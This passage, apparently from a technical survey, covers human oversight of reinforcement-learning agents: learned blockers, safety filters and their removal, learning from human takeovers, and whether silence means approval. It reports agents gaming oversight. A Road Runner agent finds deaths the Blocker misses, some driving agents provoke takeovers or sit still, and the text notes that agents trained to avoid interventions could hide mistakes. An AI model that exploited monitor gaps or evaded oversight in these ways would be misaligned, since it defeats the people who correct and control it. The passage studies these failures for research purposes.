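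A learned Blocker does not guarantee silent-human equivalence, because it is a classifier and can block harmless actions that the person would have allowed. It can therefore still affect what the agent does after the person retires. A program with a stored list does have this equivalence, because the list stays empty if the person never blocks anything. Saunders and colleagues accepted some false alarms from the Blocker to miss as few catastrophes as possible. They suggest starting with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many safe actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the game. If the person has never blocked anything, the classifier has no examples of danger to learn from, and the safest choice is not to install it.

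### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. Agents often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where scoring is easier than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for most of the training run. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker, presumably trained on few examples like this, did not block these deaths, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

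Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000. Labelling mistakes had therefore caused much, but not all, of the problem.

The same thing can happen whenever a reward-seeking agent trains against a fixed classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 999 of 1,000 kinds of catastrophic action and misses one. An agent that tries them at random gets past the classifier 0.1% of the time. If the blocked kinds bring a penalty and the missed kind brings a reward, the agent learns to repeat the missed one until all its attempts get through. Testing the classifier on frames the researchers set aside earlier won't reveal this, because they come from an agent that hadn't yet found the gap. People could return to label new data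 as the agent's behaviour changes, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, but then the system still needs human oversight.

### How long the person must watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

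The estimate depends heavily on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe, so a safer agent makes it harder to train a Blocker. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. The same problem appeared in Space Invaders, where the agent starts on the left. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and rarely went near the others. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

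Harder games would take a person much longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and the researchers estimate that overseeing it would take a person at least a year. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they consider the fastest a person could work, it would take about 2,800 hours. They concluded that their method wouldn't scale to such games without further advances, such as agents that seek out catastrophes early in training or programs that call the person only in unfamiliar situations.

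Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a shorter version of *Trial without Error*, leave out Road Runner and understate the labour the Blocker saved. They report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours and that labelling all 5 million training frames would have taken 125 hours, but at that rate it would have taken 500 hours.

### Taking the blocker away

Saunders and colleagues never removed the Blocker from their main agents, but they tested whether penalties alone would keep an agent safe. A person blocked catastrophes at first, and after that the agent was penalized for them but not stopped. In Pong, the penalty exceeded the best possible score by 46 points, yet the agent still entered the forbidden zone occasionally, and the rate never fell to zero. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a slippery lava grid,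 where an agent without protection earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes mainly because of forgetting. An agent that avoids a catastrophe gets no new experience of it, so further training can erase what it learned. While learning continued, the protected agent attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in 83. With learning switched off, the rate fell to about one in 330, and it fell to zero when the agent also took only its most probable action. This suggests that designers can remove the Blocker more safely if they switch off learning first. But these rates come from tests with the Blocker still running. Without it, a single mistake could put the agent in situations it had never seen.

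More recent experiments have removed the protection entirely. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake and a shield, a program that calculates the risk of each move and blocks dangerous ones. In some versions, the agent also received a penalty for each blocked move, much as in Abel and colleagues' design. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal behind a filter that corrected its velocity just enough to avoid obstacles. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) used a similar filter with three robots crossing a space with four obstacles. The results below are all for agents tested without protection.

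| Test | Trained without protection | Trained with protection only | Trained with protection and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake: games won out of 1,000 | 870 | 698 | 741 or 776, depending on the shield |
| One robot: successful runs | 51.4% | 38.7% | 92.7% |
| Three robots: episodes with a collision | Not reported | 98.3% | 44.0% |

In the first two tests, agents trained with only protection did worse once it was removed than agents that had never had it. With protection still in place, every Snake agent won more than 900 games, and the single robot trained with only the filter succeeded 98.8% of the time. Good results during protected training are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe on its own.

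Penalties helped, but not always enough. In Snake, they closed less than half of the gap. In Yang and colleagues' test, a robot trained with penalties and no filter succeeded 91.9% of the time, so the filter added little to the final policy, though it prevented accidents during training. In the test with three robots, penalties more than halved the collision rate, but the robots reached their goals only 11.4% of the time.

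Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes. If a robot proposes to drive straight at an obstacle and the filter steers it around, the robot may still reach its goal, and the learning algorithm then credits the dangerous proposal. Adding a penalty or recording the executed action can correct this. But the filter also keeps the robot out of near-collisions, so it never learns to get out of them.

Their solution addresses both problems. The robots learn only from the actions they actually executed, which by itself cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0%. The researchers also create near-collision situations, record the action the filter would take in each, and train the robots to copy those actions. Robots that could sense only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes run without the filter. If those episodes are pooled, the result is compatible with a true collision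 rate of up to about 0.17%. When the researchers used a policy trained with three robots on a team of 16, 7% of episodes had a collision.

This approach depends on a filter that gives correct answers in situations nobody has encountered. A formula based on distances can do that, but a classifier trained on a person's blocks would pass its mistakes on to the agent. In all three removal tests, the protection came from a formula or a model of the task, so the Pong measurements seem to be the closest evidence on removing a blocker that learned from a person. Even when the filter is a formula, the agent can lose its safety guarantee once the filter is removed. *HULK* (2026) trains a humanoid robot behind an approximate filter, then removes the filter, and states that the final policy doesn't inherit its ideal safety guarantee.

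A designer can also remove protection gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent relies too heavily on its shield to cope if the shield disappears suddenly, and proposes applying it with a probability that falls over time. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a robot whose filter faded out learned to avoid obstacles, and by the end of training the filter rarely had to act. Fading works by letting the agent make some of the mistakes the filter would have prevented. That is acceptable if a mistake only wastes time, but not if the aim is to avoid even one catastrophe.

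Other researchers keep the protection permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best safe policy behind a filter that prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, provided the same filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned filter in both training and deployment so that the agent learns to work with it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a learned filter running. Its simulated humanoid stayed safe 99.95% of the time in a walking task while retaining 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. The paper doesn't claim a formal guarantee, because the filter only approximates the ideal one. Some designs keep the person too. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned system decides when and how to correct a robot, but a human can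 still take over if that system fails.

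## What do takeovers teach robots and driving agents?

When a person blocks an action, the agent learns only that the action was wrong. In a takeover, the person also demonstrates what to do instead, often for several seconds. Takeover systems collect nearly the same data as one another, but they train their agents on it in very different ways. Some of these agents can't learn anything without a person.

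### One takeover, step by step

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive down a corridor without hitting obstacles or people. Their system, PVP4Real, repeats the same loop every 0.2 seconds while a person supervises with a joystick. Suppose someone walks in front of the robot:

1. The agent receives the latest camera images, s, and proposes a command aₙ, such as "forward at half speed".
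2. The program checks whether the supervisor is using the joystick. If not, it sends aₙ to the robot unchanged.
3. If the supervisor is braking, the program sends the supervisor's command, aₕ, and the robot stops.
4. The program stores s, any commands given and the next images, s′. Takeover steps go into one buffer and all other steps into another.
5. The learner draws the same number of steps from each buffer and updates the agent's neural networks.

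The program never waits for approval, so an idle joystick need not add delay. As with other overrides, the agent must learn about consequences from the executed command, aₕ. The replaced command, aₙ, is useful only as an example of a command the person rejected.

### Copying the correction

The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce a person's recorded demonstrations. But small errors take the agent into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *RLIF* that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the episode's length. DAgger, an older method, reduces this to linear growth by letting the agent act and asking an expert what they would have done in each situation.

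DAgger is awkward for human experts. They have to give commands without being fully in control of the car, which feels like steering with a lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes driving less safe and probably makes the labels worse. Their version is human-gated, meaning that the person decides when to take control and then has all of it. The training loop is short:

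- Let the agent act. Whenever the person takes over, add each pair (s, aₕ) to the dataset D.
- Train the policy π on all of D by minimising −Σ log π(aₕ | s), which makes the person's actions more probable.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for the agent's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained agent will drive well. It outperformed both DAgger and behavioural cloning in simulation and in a real car. But it learns nothing from the steps the agent drove itself, and an agent that only copies corrections can't improve on them.

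### Learning values without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, wanted to use all the driving data without having to write a reward function. Their agent, HACO, chooses actions to maximise

Q(s, a) + αH(π) − Q_int(s, a).

Q is a proxy value, because the agent receives no reward to estimate. On takeover steps, training lowers the difference Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ), so the person's action gets the higher score. On all steps, a further update passes these scores back to earlier states. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the agent varies its actions more, and α sets its weight. Q_int is the expected discounted cost of future takeovers. The agent pays this cost only on the first step of each takeover, and the amount depends on how much the two commands differ:

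C = 1 − (aₙ · aₕ)/(|aₙ||aₕ|).

If the agent proposes 0.5 for steering and 0.5 for throttle, and the person chooses −0.5 and 0.5, the dot product is zero and the cost is 1. The cost is 0 if the two commands point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues found that both parts of the takeover cost were necessary. Without Q_int, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, forcing the person to take over every time. It had learned to provoke takeovers because the person's actions had high proxy values. With a flat cost of 1 per takeover, the agent never left the starting point. People react late, so a flat cost can penalize an action that was already correct. The cosine formula assigns a low cost in that case because the agent and the person agree. Both altered agents had a success rate of zero when they drove alone.

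Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplified the scheme. Their method, PVP, assigns a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced. On takeover steps it minimises

[Q(s, aₕ) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]²,

and on all steps it also minimises

[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²,

where a is the executed action. The second term is the Q-learning error without a reward. It passes the labels back, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a move into a state whose best action has a value of 1 is worth 0.99, and an action ten steps away is worth about 0.90. In the driving test described below, removing this term cut the success rate from 86% to 22%.

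An apparently simpler design would reward the agent with +1 for the person's actions and −1 for its own rejected ones. But a reinforcement learner needs to know what happened after each action, and nobody knows what the rejected action would have led to, so only the +1 is usable. When Peng and colleagues tried using the +1 alone, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving, just as HACO did without its takeover cost.

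PVP4Real uses the same values and adds HG-DAgger's imitation loss to the policy update, which keeps the policy close to actions the person demonstrated.

### Keeping the task reward, or penalising the takeover

HIL-SERL, the robot system that Luo and colleagues used to assemble motherboards, keeps the task reward from its classifier, which is 1 when the robot finishes the job and 0 otherwise. For every stored step, whether the robot or the person chose the action, the learner minimises

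[Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, a′))]²,

where a′ is an action drawn from the agent's current policy. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with high values, with a small bonus for entropy. A correction has no special status in this formula. If it leads to success, its value rises, and if the robot finds a faster way, the robot's own action ends up with the higher value. Luo and colleagues report that on average their policies had about twice the success rate of imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data, and finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast.

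RLIF applies the same kind of learner to tasks without a reward function. It labels each step as follows:

- If the person takes over at time t, the reward for the agent's step at t − 1 is −1.
- The reward for every other step is 0.

If the agent is heading for a single takeover, and the penalised action is ten steps away, the present action is worth −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers, and the person only has to notice a mistake, not correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, while RLIF teaches it to avoid getting so close to a collision.

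RLIF trains the agent solely to avoid its supervisor's interventions, which is the opposite of safe interruptibility. That is harmless only if behaving well is the easiest way to avoid them. An agent could instead avoid them by staying still, as HACO's car did, or by hiding its mistakes. RLIF also depends on people intervening at the right times. If they took over at random, the penalties would carry no information about the agent's driving.

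In simulation, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants, and its advantage was largest when the expert was poor. Most of that evidence comes from programmed experts, although Luo, Dong and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot with a human operator.

### If nobody takes over

These objectives have very different consequences when the person never touches the controls.

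| Method | What still trains the agent | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Only demonstrations collected beforehand, if there are any | Nothing from its own driving |
| HACO | The entropy bonus | To act as randomly as possible |
| PVP | An update with no reward and no labels | Nothing about the task |
| RLIF | A reward of 0 on every step | No reason to prefer one policy to another |
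| HIL-SERL | The task reward and earlier demonstrations | The task, if it succeeds often enough |

The entries for HACO and PVP follow from their formulas, and neither paper tests training without labels. In PVP without labels, every update moves a Q-value towards γ times another Q-value. At a stable solution, the largest absolute Q-value, M, can therefore be at most γM, and since γ is less than 1, M must be 0. PVP also removes random exploration, because unpredictable driving tired its supervisors, so the agent would keep taking the actions its initial network produced. The program might fail before then, since half of each training batch should come from a buffer that would be empty.

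As with TAMER, silent-human equivalence has no useful meaning for these reward-free methods, because the baseline would have nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues, instead compare their agents with standard reinforcement learners that receive a programmer-written reward. This comparison shows whether supervision can replace a reward function, but not how an idle supervisor affects the agent.

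HIL-SERL's baseline is its predecessor, SERL, which learns from demonstrations without corrections. If the operator never uses the controller, HIL-SERL should behave as it would with the controller removed. Even without corrections, training relies on human help, because the operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations and the reward classifier also learns from human data. Similarly, *ReF-HIL* (2026), a newer method for robot arms, starts each task with 20 successful demonstrations.

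A robot can be offered a reward for success and still never earn it. Suppose a robot without demonstrations inserts a part by luck once in 10,000 tries, and each try takes ten seconds. It would take about 28 hours on average to earn its first reward. A person who guides it to success once can save most of that time, which may be why Luo and colleagues found corrections crucial for hard tasks even though the reward was always available.

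### Success with a person and success alone

A supervisor, like a safety filter, can make a robot look more competent in training than it is alone. If the robot succeeds alone in half its attempts and the supervisor saves nine out of ten of the rest, the recorded success rate in training is 95%.

HACO and PVP learned to drive in the MetaDrive simulator, with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The first two rows of the table come from Li and colleagues, whose supervisor used a steering wheel. The other rows come from Peng and colleagues' comparison, in which people used a keyboard. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and IWR is an imitation method that gives extra weight to takeover steps.

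| Agent | Human steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| SAC with a reward | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO, repeated | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |

HG-DAgger had fewer crashes in training than PVP, but its supervisor was driving 76% of the time, and the agent almost never reached its destination when it drove alone. Crashes during training therefore measure how well the person and agent drive together, and the count can be low even when the agent has learned very little.

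HACO and PVP had low crash totals mostly because they trained for far fewer steps than the standard learners, TD3 and SAC. PVP had about 1.9 crashes per thousand steps, while TD3 had 1.7 over its million steps. HACO had 1.0, against 2.8 for SAC. These rates don't show that supervision failed to prevent crashes, because the standard learners' averages include long periods after they had learned to drive. Even the person driving alone with the keyboard had 1.3 crashes per thousand steps.

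The two results for HACO are hard to reconcile. Its success rate fell from 83% to 14% in the later comparison, although all three of its creators worked on both papers. The controller explains only part of the drop, since Peng and colleagues found that HACO reached 36% with a steering wheel and 0% with a gamepad. They suggest that gamepad users push the stick to its limits, and that HACO's values can grow without bound for such actions, whereas PVP's labels keep its values near ±1. PVP succeeded in 81% to 92% of tests across the three devices. But the later experiments also used different software, and most of the human-supervised methods seem to have had only one run each. Peng and colleagues also reported each agent's best checkpoint, which makes every result look somewhat better than a user could expect.

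How people intervene also affects what the agent learns. When Li and colleagues asked supervisors to take over rarely and drive for longer each time, HACO's success rate was only 40%. Supervisors also tended to brake when they rescued the car, so the agent learned to drive slowly and give way often.

PVP4Real applied these ideas to real robots. Its robots trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole session took under 15 minutes. In the corridor, the trained delivery robot completed all 20 trials of driving straight and all 20 emergency stops, and it avoided static obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%. Behavioural cloning, with about the same amount of human data, succeeded in between 25% and 60% of trials on each of the four tests.

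PVP4Real also trained a four-legged robot to follow a person. The robot kept up with sharp turns in all 20 trials, though nobody had demonstrated a sharp turn in training. The cloned policy lost the person every time. Takeovers have an advantage here over the safety filters that keep a robot out of near-collisions, because the agent gets into some trouble before the person reacts, and the person then shows it how to get out. Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and PVP4Real was not compared with another takeover method on the real robots.

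Robot arms have harder tasks, and the gap between methods is wide. *OHP-RL* compares six of them on a real arm, with these success rates after training, without a person:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, adapted to a rare reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
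| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SiLRI trains a second policy to imitate the corrections and pulls the main policy towards it. HACO's failure suggests that takeovers are a poor substitute for a task reward when the task needs precise contact. Driving may suit reward-free learning better, because a supervisor sees most mistakes as they happen and there is something to correct on nearly every stretch of road. Adding a reward didn't help in PVP's driving test.

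HIL-SERL's low scores contrast with the near-perfect results in its own paper, where the tasks were different and the robots trained for up to 2.5 hours. But HACO also did much better in its own paper than in later comparisons, so a new method's lead over older ones deserves some caution until another group reproduces it.

### How good are human corrections?

All these methods make assumptions about when people take over and how well they then control the agent. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested those assumptions with eight participants experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. The 24 runs totaled about 200,000 steps, and people were in control for about 40,000 of them.

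The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and a critic network that estimates Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the best available policy. V*(s) is the corresponding value of state s. They used the critic to judge both the robot's actions and the participants'.

Participants tended to step in when the robot's progress over several steps, V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), had stalled or turned negative. They didn't usually react to one bad action, and the relative value of the robot's proposed actions was almost the same just before takeovers as at other times. A model based on stalled progress identified 61% of the steps with a human intervention in new data, against 45% for a model based on single bad actions. However, only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place.

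This matters for RLIF, which puts its penalty on the step just before the takeover. If the robot has been stuck for several seconds, that step may be no worse than the ones before it. Discounting spreads the penalty backwards, but learning which earlier choice caused the problem takes a lot of data.

The corrections were often poor. The reference critic scored the person's action higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, when chance would give about 50%. After a person's corrective action, the goal was on average 3.16 times as many steps away as it would have been after the best action. For demonstrations of the whole task, the ratio was 1.91. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than it was at the start of the takeover.

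People probably did somewhat better than these figures suggest. The critic learned alongside one solution, such as grasping an object from the left, and may undervalue a person's actions when they start to grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that participants often pursued a different strategy from the one the robot finally learned. Participants also had to judge depth from two camera views on a screen. Comparing single actions also misses part of what a takeover does. If a robot is going back and forth, each movement may look reasonable, and the person helps by breaking the pattern.

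### Treating corrections as hints

Suppose the best action in some state is worth 0.9, the robot proposes one worth 0.8, and the person replaces it with one worth 0.7. Imitation makes the person's action more likely. PVP labels the person's action +1 and the robot's better action −1. HIL-SERL eventually learns the true values, but early in training its estimates are all close to zero, so they do little to favor the person's action.

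Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives corrected actions a small bonus b. It trains two critics. The task critic, Q_T, learns from the task reward as in HIL-SERL. The optimistic critic, Q_O, learns from the target

r + b·I + γQ_T(s′, a′),

where I is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximises Q_O(s, a), with a weak imitation term that makes the person's actions slightly more probable. If b is 0.05, the person's action looks best while the critics know nothing, so the robot tries it. Once the estimates are accurate, that action scores 0.75 against 0.8 for the robot's own, and the robot can ignore the bad advice. A bonus of 0.2 would raise it to 0.9 and mislead the robot for longer.

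The second critic prevents the agent from provoking takeovers. With only one critic, a bonus of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover lasting 20 steps would be worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01, or about 1.82. That is more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the agent would have a reason to get stuck. Q-OIL takes the future value in the target from the task critic, which contains no bonuses, so the bonuses don't raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. When the researchers merged the critics in simulation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

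As people intervene less, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the stored data, so the bonus has less influence. The imitation term has a fixed weight, though, so old corrections can still affect the policy. If nobody ever intervenes and there are no demonstrations, both critics estimate the same task values and Q-OIL can learn the task. Its run would still differ from that of a learner with one critic, because the second network starts from different random weights.

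OHP-RL uses a gate to decide how much a correction should count. In states where someone took over, it adds

β(s)·(|a − aₕ| − |a − aₙ|)

to the policy's loss, which moves the policy's action a towards the person's command and away from the rejected one. The gate β is a network that learns to output σ(Q(s, aₕ) − Q(s, a)) in those states and 0 in states that the agent handled alone, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the earlier example, the target is σ(0.7 − 0.8), or about 0.48, so a slightly bad correction counts almost as much as a slightly good one. With a task reward of at most 1, the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73 if the entropy bonus is ignored.

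On the bell task, a gate with a constant target of 0.5 still reached 100% success, though more slowly, while a fixed weight with no learned gate reached 76%. Making the target depend on action values may therefore matter less than pulling the gate towards 0 elsewhere. The human data also affects training before any takeover, because OHP-RL starts with demonstrations in its correction buffer.

The best evidence against imitating corrections closely comes from an experiment that deliberately made them worse. In the sandbag task, operators normally steered the robot back towards the right path. When they only moved it somewhere safe, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. SiLRI imitates the corrections more directly, so it learned to move to safety instead of finishing the task.

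Q-OIL also learned the fastest of six methods when four real people trained them on two simulated tasks. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. In a task that required two arms to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 tests. Reinforcement learning with ordinary imitation never succeeded, although its supervisor had been in control for 25% of training, compared with 18% for Q-OIL. In a coffee bean pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten tests and ordinary imitation with reinforcement learning in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

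Q-OIL's lead was largest when the supervising experts were poor. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used simulated experts who always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive.

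## Does silence from the human mean approval?

In Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments, people let the robot act on its own for about four-fifths of its training. Someone who watches a robot and leaves it alone presumably thinks it is doing well enough, so an agent that ignores silence discards evidence about most of what it does. But an agent that learns from silence also changes when nobody is there, so it can't have silent-human equivalence.

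### What a silent step is worth

Suppose a teacher corrects 80% of an agent's errors and, by mistake, 5% of its correct actions. The teacher is then silent after 20% of errors and 95% of correct actions. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(correct | silence) = (0.95 × 0.5)/(0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

If the teacher has left the room, silence follows every action, so

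P(correct | silence) = (1 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The agent receives the same input whether the teacher is present or absent. If it raises its estimate to 0.83, it departs from the baseline when the teacher is absent, but if it stays at 0.5, it ignores evidence when the teacher is present. Every learning rule has this problem unless the agent has some other clue about whether the teacher is there.

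Repetition makes the mistake worse. Each time an agent that assumes an attentive teacher tries the action and hears nothing, it multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. After three silent tries it is 99% sure, even if the room is empty. A more careful agent might start with a 50% chance that the room has been empty all along. Its confidence in the action peaks at about 65% after three tries and then drifts back towards 50%, because an attentive teacher would eventually have corrected even a right action by mistake, so a long silence suggests an empty room. This limits the damage, but the agent still doesn't match the baseline.

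### Teachers who praise and teachers who correct

The calculation assumes a teacher who mainly corrects errors. Other teachers praise good actions and ignore bad ones, so their silence is a sign of failure. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, model this difference with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action they judge correct, and stays silent with probability μ⁻ after one they judge wrong. Then

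P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ and
P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

The table uses these formulas with an even prior and an ε of 0.05. "Usually silent" means a silence probability of 0.9, and the other entries mean a probability of 0.1.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Chance that a silent step was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 50% |
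| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 14% |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 86% |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 50% |

Silence carries no information whenever μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal. An absent trainer is the extreme case, with both equal to 1.

Silence means approval only from a punishment-focused trainer, and Loftin and colleagues found very few. They counted 125 reward-focused participants, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. The counts total 227, but the two studies described in the paper had 169 users, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

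In both studies, people trained an animated dog online to chase rats from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points, and the trainer used the keyboard to reward or punish the dog's choice of direction. The first study, with 126 users, tested an algorithm called SABL, which treats feedback as labels that may be wrong. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of SABL sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that, like TAMER, skipped silent steps and 19% for one that counted silence as a reward of 0. SABL assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence too, so its lead must come from how it handled explicit feedback and isn't evidence for learning from silence.

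The second study compared SABL with I-SABL, which estimates what a trainer's silence means. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, I-SABL can check how often the trainer was silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of I-SABL sessions, compared with 23% of SABL sessions. I-SABL was no faster at getting half or three-quarters of the task right, presumably because it first needed explicit feedback to identify the trainer's strategy. All 43 users came from dog-training forums, and only 26 finished training at least one dog.

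Experiments with simulated trainers showed how much a wrong assumption about silence can slow learning. In a 15-by-15 grid, the agent had to work out which of 192 possible tasks the trainer had in mind. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Agent's assumption about silence | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 51 |
| Silence means nothing | 153 | 191 |
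| Opposite of the truth | Failed in most runs | Failed in most runs |
| Learned during training (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |

A punishment-focused trainer gave only 11 pieces of feedback on average when the agent interpreted silence correctly, whereas a balanced trainer gave about 40. Silence can save a trainer a lot of work, but an agent that misinterprets it may never learn the task.

### Telling teachers what their silence will mean

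A designer could try to avoid the ambiguity by telling teachers how the agent will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), with 26 people and the game Pac-Man. The teachers watched videos of games played by the experimenters, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average they were silent 30% of the time.

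After two videos, the researchers told 13 teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake. They told the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same two videos, so the researchers could compare judgements of equivalent moves. A Q-learner used each person's labels through policy shaping, the label-counting method described earlier, with an assumed accuracy of 70%. These are its average scores over 1,000 games:

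| Instructions to the teacher | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Nothing said about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| Silence means it could do better | 459 | 410 |

Telling teachers that silence meant approval made their data less useful, perhaps because they labelled fewer good moves. The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as a "good" label improved learning on both boards, and it worked better even for teachers who had been told that silence would count against Pac-Man.

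The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so an agent could benefit from treating silence as approval whatever the teachers meant by it. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that people naturally use silence to approve. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by labelling every move in the videos "good" or every move "bad". The all-good labels worked significantly better, although they contained no human judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the moves contributes to their result and call for tests in other tasks.

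The experiment also did not include an absent teacher. If an agent trained with nobody there and counted silence as "right", the policy-shaping formula would give an action it had tried five times a weight of 0.99, against 0.5 for an untried one. The agent would therefore favour whatever it happened to try first, by a factor of two at most. Once it had tried every action many times, all the weights would approach 1 and the bias would disappear, so the final policy may be the same as the baseline's even though the training run differs.

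Counting silence as "wrong" does far more damage. Each try then multiplies an action's weight by roughly 0.43 (0.3/0.7), so the agent keeps switching to whichever action it has tried least. If the agent's own estimates always give every action at least some minimum probability, it ends up choosing all of them about equally often, no matter how much it has learned about their rewards.

### Silence as "good enough"

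People who supervise robots mostly step in to correct errors, so their silence is more naturally read as approval. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that silence means the robot's action was good enough, since a person may let a mediocre action pass. In outline, the paper constrains the values the agent assigns to actions, so that actions the person lets pass fall on the acceptable side of a threshold and actions that prompt an intervention fall on the other.

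If the threshold is 0.6, silence after an action worth 0.7 gives the same constraint as silence after one worth 0.9, so the agent can't tell from silence which is better. Silence can still help it distinguish safe driving from dangerous driving. In tests with a human expert on real and simulated driving, the agent started from scratch and learned to avoid collisions using about one minute of expert control, not counting the time the expert spent watching. If nobody had been watching, the same rule would have marked every action as acceptable, including the ones that caused collisions.

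Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in more closely. A person supervising a robot usually has to decide before seeing its next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. If the person would take action a in state s, the probability that they intervene is

Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

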